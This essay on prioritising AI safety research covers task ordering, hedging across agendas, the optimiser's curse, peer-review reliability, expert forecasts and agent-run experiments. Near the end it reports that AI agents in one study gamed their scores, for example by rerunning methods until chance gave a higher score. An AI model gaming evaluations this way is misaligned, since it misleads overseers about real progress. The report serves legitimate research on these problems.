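Researchers should do the tasks with the highest rates first. For example, the log-tampering team might need 12 weeks to collect records of agents at work, with a 90% chance of success. It might need two weeks to find out whether tampering leaves a recognisable trace in a model's activations, with a 65% chance that it does:

| Task | Time | Chance of success | Failure rate per week |
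|---|---|---|---|
| Collect records | 12 weeks | 90% | 0.009 |
| Look for a trace | 2 weeks | 65% | 0.215 |

The team should look for a trace first, using a few examples written by hand. There is a 35% chance that this fails, in which case the team can skip 12 weeks of collecting records, so starting here saves 4.2 weeks on average. Starting with the records would save only 0.2 weeks on average.

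The best order is sometimes less clear. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If researchers discover failures only at the end of a task, doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for doing the hard one first. If they can discover failures at any point, the hard task has a slightly higher failure rate per hour and should come first. Steinhardt admits that such numbers are made up, so the rule is most useful when the difference is large.

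He also advises researchers to look for easily obtained evidence about every task before finishing any of them. One method is to replace a difficult component with a version that uses information the real one wouldn't have, which shows how well the whole system could possibly work. If even that version barely helps, there is no need to build the real one. Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment had a similar upper limit, because they also trained a model directly on the correct answers.

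Steinhardt warns that one failed experiment may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, so he asks why it failed and whether other versions would fail for the same reason. His evidence for the whole approach is mainly his own experience. He made little progress for more than a year before adopting it, then finished a project every four months on average, though he also made other changes.

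### Why a field should spread its effort

In *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Cotton-Barratt (2017) asks what mix of work the field should have. Even if everyone agreed on the best agenda, it would be a mistake for everyone to work on it.

Philosophers of science have long distinguished believing an idea from working on it. Larry Laudan argued in the 1970s that scientists can reasonably pursue a theory they don't accept, for example because scientists using it have recently been solving problems quickly. Someone who gives agent foundations a 5% chance of success can still want a few people to work on it. Philip Kitcher later argued that a scientific community can do better by dividing its members between rival approaches, even when everyone agrees which approach is more likely to be right.

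Suppose that an agenda has a 50% chance of solving a problem with 100 researchers and a 45% chance with 60. A rival agenda has a 30% chance with the other 40. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.55 \times 0.70 = 61.5\%$$

This is better than the 50% chance if everyone worked on the leading agenda. But if the rival could succeed only when the leader also did, splitting the researchers would lower the chance to 45%. A field should therefore pursue agendas that rest on different assumptions. Even if two methods look different, they are a poor hedge for each other if both rely on models writing down their reasoning.

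Researchers left to themselves may all choose the leading agenda. Kitcher noticed that ambition can draw some of them to other agendas, because someone who wants credit for a discovery may have a better chance in a less crowded area. Funders can also help by paying for some work they consider second best.

Returning to abandoned ideas can also be worthwhile. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can't tell whether an approach failed because it was bad or because the problem was hard. In the model, the best strategy never returns to an abandoned approach if the difficulty is known, but alternates between new and old approaches if it is unknown, since repeated failure with other approaches suggests that the first may just have needed more time. Interpretability researchers did something similar when they went back to individual neurons after years of work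 on sparse autoencoders.

Wu also finds that people who receive only part of the reward for success try fewer approaches than their funder would like, and stay with each too long. Under some conditions, the funder does best with a contract under which early failure is tolerated or even rewarded. A grant that lets a team drop an idea after three months and keep its funding for a new one would have a similar effect.

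*Exploit or Explore?*, a study of scientific laboratories, found in simulations that the labs would have produced substantially less, and received substantially fewer citations, if they had not explored. This is some evidence for spreading effort across agendas, but citations are a poor measure of safety, and the value of exploration doesn't justify funding an agenda that is likely to do net harm.

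### Objections to these estimates

The most obvious objection is that the inputs are invented. In the discussion of *Just take the expected value*, a commenter points out that it is hard to check anyone's estimate of a complicated event with many unknown causes. A funder who already likes the log-tampering monitor can double its estimated benefit by raising the counterfactual share from 25% to 50%, and nobody can prove the higher figure wrong.

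Cotton-Barratt replies that people who choose between such problems already make these judgments without writing them down. Writing the numbers down lets others find the source of a disagreement, as with the two funders who differed only about whether alignment is hard. This is a good reason to make estimates, but not to treat them as precise. A funder can also reduce the temptation to cheat by having a sceptic fill in the same formula separately.

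Multiplying many estimates also compounds small errors. If each of the four fractions in the monitor example is actually 30% below the funder's estimate, the benefit is $36 million instead of $150 million. The expected harm also falls, to about $30 million, because the monitor is less likely to come into use. The net benefit is then about $6 million, less than a third of the cost.

The multiplication can also make an agenda look worse than it is, because it includes only one path to a benefit. If the monitor fails, the team's logs might still help someone else. Linear probes became useful by a path that no estimate in 2016 would have included. A funder can add the other paths separately. The monitor would prevent $750 million of counterfactual damage if it came into use. A 5% chance of an equal benefit in the 80% of cases where it isn't used would add $30 million. But every agenda might have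 unexpected benefits, so applicants should have to name the ones they want counted.

Some estimates depend almost entirely on a tiny chance of a huge benefit. A 1% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage is worth $1 billion, while a 0.1% chance is worth $100 million. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart by intuition, and doing so by track record would take hundreds of similar projects. Such chances should still count, because the purpose of much safety research is to prevent rare disasters. A sensible response is to limit how much of the budget depends on them and to look for early results that would make the larger probability more believable.

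The last problem remains even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose ten agendas are each worth exactly $50 million, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $30 million. The highest estimate will average about $96 million, so a funder who picks the agenda with the highest estimate will choose one that looks almost twice as good as it is. The option with the highest estimate is probably overestimated, which decision analysts call the *optimiser's curse*.

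The curse is worst when there is little evidence. The top-ranked area in O'Brien and colleagues' survey had a perfect importance score, but from only three raters. Oversight of AI agents, which ranked fourth, averaged 4.67 from nine raters. With so few ratings, their order means very little.

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move uncertain estimates further. If the true values of agendas have a standard deviation $\sigma_v$ around an average $m$, and an estimate $e$ has an error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the corrected estimate is

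$$m + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(e - m)$$

Suppose that the average agenda is worth $50 million and that true values have a standard deviation of $20 million. If a speculative agenda is estimated at $100 million with a standard error of $30 million, a Bayesian adjustment toward the average lowers the estimate to about $65 million. If a well-studied agenda is estimated at $80 million with a standard error of $10 million, the same adjustment lowers the estimate only to $74 million, so the well-studied agenda is the better choice.

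This correction needs a realistic average and spread, and nobody has measured either for AI safety agendas. A large funder could start by comparing what its grants from five years ago achieved with what it expected them to achieve.

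## How well experts predict which research will succeed

Comparing old grants with their results takes years. Until funders do it, the best evidence about forecasts of research success comes from studies of ordinary AI research, in which people judged papers or ideas and someone later checked the judgments.

Experts can forecast whether an experiment will work, whether other researchers will value the paper, or whether the research will reduce harm. Research can easily succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. For example, a monitor for log tampering might do well in tests and win a conference prize but reduce no harm because no developer installs it. There is decent evidence on how well experts judge papers and predict experiments, but hardly any on how well they predict reductions in harm.

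### Whether reviewers agree about a finished paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as organisers in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but both accepted only 22 of the same papers. A different committee would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

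Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers from the 2021 conference. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them. On average they accepted 22.7%, and two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on

$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 = 35.1\%$$

The reviewers did better than a lottery, but not by much, and about half of the accepted papers would again have been different. Some of these disagreements were close calls, and the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if borderline decisions count as agreement.

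Picking the very best papers was harder. The two committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and agreed on only three. A funder who can afford only a few of many good proposals has a similar task.

Researchers were also unreliable judges of their own papers. In a survey at the same conference, authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, but the acceptance rate was about 26%. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

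Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to personal opinion. They divided each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$, $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal view of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the organisers corrected for generosity, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Adding reviewers would make decisions more consistent, though each extra one would help less than the last.

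Reviewers can also agree without being right. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and learn nothing about quality. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

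"Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review: Revisiting the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment" found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. It concludes that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. That is plausible, although accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Citations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness to safety, because a paper on a new training method can attract thousands of them by making models more capable, not safer.

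### Predicting results from a plan

The NeurIPS reviewers judged finished papers with results, whereas a funder usually has only a plan. To test how much harder plans are to judge, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*) paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already rated. Human researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Six of the 43 ideas were about safety.

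Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers could change details of the experiment but not the basic method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on each project. Another 58 experts then reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average scores, out of 10, were:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
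|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects began, reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas. Once the projects were finished, they scored the human ideas higher, though with so few projects that difference could be chance. The early scores were even worse at predicting how individual ideas would turn out, as the correlation between overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas.

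One reason is that the first reviewers had to assume the method would work. "This is pretty hard to predict," one wrote. The later reviewers could see whether it did, and also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. Six of the AI ideas called for expensive studies with human participants and lost some of their appeal because the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Removing those six ideas did not change the main result.

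The study is too small to show that advance ratings are worthless. With 19 human ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.3 and 0.6. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of AI-generated ideas today. The study still gives funders good reason to be cautious about ranking proposals by how exciting they seem.

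Choosing the better of two ideas might be easier than scoring each one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs, with five voting on each pair. The topics included alignment, and most experts had published on the topic they judged.

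The experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their answers to the same questions, so some may have been lucky. They also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right 64.4% of the time.

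On 45 pairs, the experts and the trained model differed by only seven correct answers. The experts averaged nine minutes per prediction, much less than a careful funder would spend. The model did better on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, with 77% accuracy. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, it was right 63.6% of the time, but that sample is too small to rule out guessing.

Accuracy of 64% would be useful to a team with more ideas than computing time, because it would pick the better of two methods 64 times in 100 instead of 50. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with much smaller models trained on public leaderboards. In both projects, however, the better idea is the one with the higher benchmark score. A model trained this way could learn to predict which defence will score well on a jailbreak test,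 but its predictions would have all the faults of the test.

### Asking experts what matters

Surveys of research priorities come closer to asking about harm. The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 areas, of which 76 received enough ratings for a "promise" score (importance times tractability). These are the top three, the bottom three and five others related to agendas discussed earlier:

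| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 8 |
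| Embedded agency (part of agent foundations) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 7 |
| Robustness to small changes in the input | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |
| Why oversized networks still learn well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| Which solutions training algorithms favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
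| How training searches for good weights | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The experts generally preferred practical tests and monitoring to theory. They also rated applied interpretability well above the analysis of features and circuits, months before Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change of priorities. That might reflect good judgment, but only a handful of people rated each area, and a change in researchers' priorities is not evidence that anyone became safer.

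Averages also hide a lot of disagreement. The seven ratings for the importance of analysing features and circuits had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points on a five-point scale, so some experts must have rated it very important and others nearly irrelevant. The 16 experts who rated the detection of hidden capabilities mostly agreed, with a standard deviation of about 0.6.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in the areas on the list, and 53 took part. The experts chose which areas to rate, so many could have been rating their own field. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check whether this raised the scores. The ranking left out areas that few experts chose to rate, including everything under privacy and fairness, as well as tests of whether AI systems can automate AI research, which has since become a central concern.

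The wording of the questions matters even more. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Experts rated importance on the assumption that developers would implement an area's solutions, and did not have to say how likely this was. If two areas have the same promise score, but developers have an 80% chance of adopting results from one and a 5% chance of adopting results from the other, the first is worth sixteen times as much, all else being equal, yet the two would rank equally.

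The ratings left out both neglectedness and any harm the research might do. One expert raised the problem of harm for the top-ranked area, because better forecasts of new abilities might also help people build more capable AI.

Two newer efforts involve more people but don't fill these gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had contributions from dozens of researchers, along with people from companies and governments, and went through several rounds of comments to reach points of broad agreement. A funder can learn from it which topics have wide support, but not whether that support is justified.

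Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks rather than research areas. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if organisations carry on as usual. They put only five risks above 10% if organisations adopt practical safeguards.

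The experts therefore expect safeguards to prevent a lot of harm. But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which research the safeguards would depend on, and they describe the percentages as beliefs, not tested forecasts. By 2031, people will know which of the catastrophes happened, but that will be a weak test of the experts' judgment because there are only 24 risks and many overlap.

Forecasts of adoption would be easier to check. A funder could ask several people for the probability that a leading developer will use a proposed monitor in a public product within two years, and then score their answers. Adoption doesn't guarantee less harm, but after a few dozen grants the funder would begin to see whose forecasts deserve attention.

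### Trying ideas instead of predicting them

Forecasting whether a method will work matters most when testing it is expensive. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, so each idea cost about $2,700 in labour to test. AI agents can now test some ideas for a few dollars.

The agents that Chen and colleagues used to reduce ten alignment failures cost about $4 an hour each to run, not counting the chips for training. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost

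$$5 \times 48 \times \$4 = \$960$$

In that time they produced roughly 150 scored methods, at about $6 each. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours of work. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues trained models with each idea and scored the results in the same way.

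The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The geometric-mean scoring was strict, but experts still submitted these ideas expecting them to work.

The agents had an advantage over the researchers. There were about four human ideas for each failure and 150 from the agents, and the agents could see their scores and try again. The researchers would probably have done better if they could have revised their ideas too, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

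A second experiment better shows how much a good initial guess matters. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so having an experienced researcher pick the starting point made little difference once the agents could try many methods and keep what worked.

Making trials easy to run also creates problems. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. Someone who looks only at the top scores could easily mistake such a result for progress, so retesting the best methods on new data becomes more important as agents try more ideas.

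This approach also requires a quick and trustworthy measure of success. Each method in the main experiment trained a small model for about half an hour. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each trial much slower, and that some failures have no benchmark.

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people check mostly by thinking hard about the arguments, and he notes that experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. If AI agents quickly produced many new theories of agency, researchers in agent foundations would disagree about those too. Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments will help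 indirectly by improving methods, such as debate, that people could use to check conceptual work.

Even when research is easy to test, quick trials can replace only some forecasts. AI agents could try 150 designs for a log-tampering monitor in two days and find the one that scores highest. A funder would still have to judge whether the test resembles the tampering that could do serious damage, and whether any developer will install that monitor.
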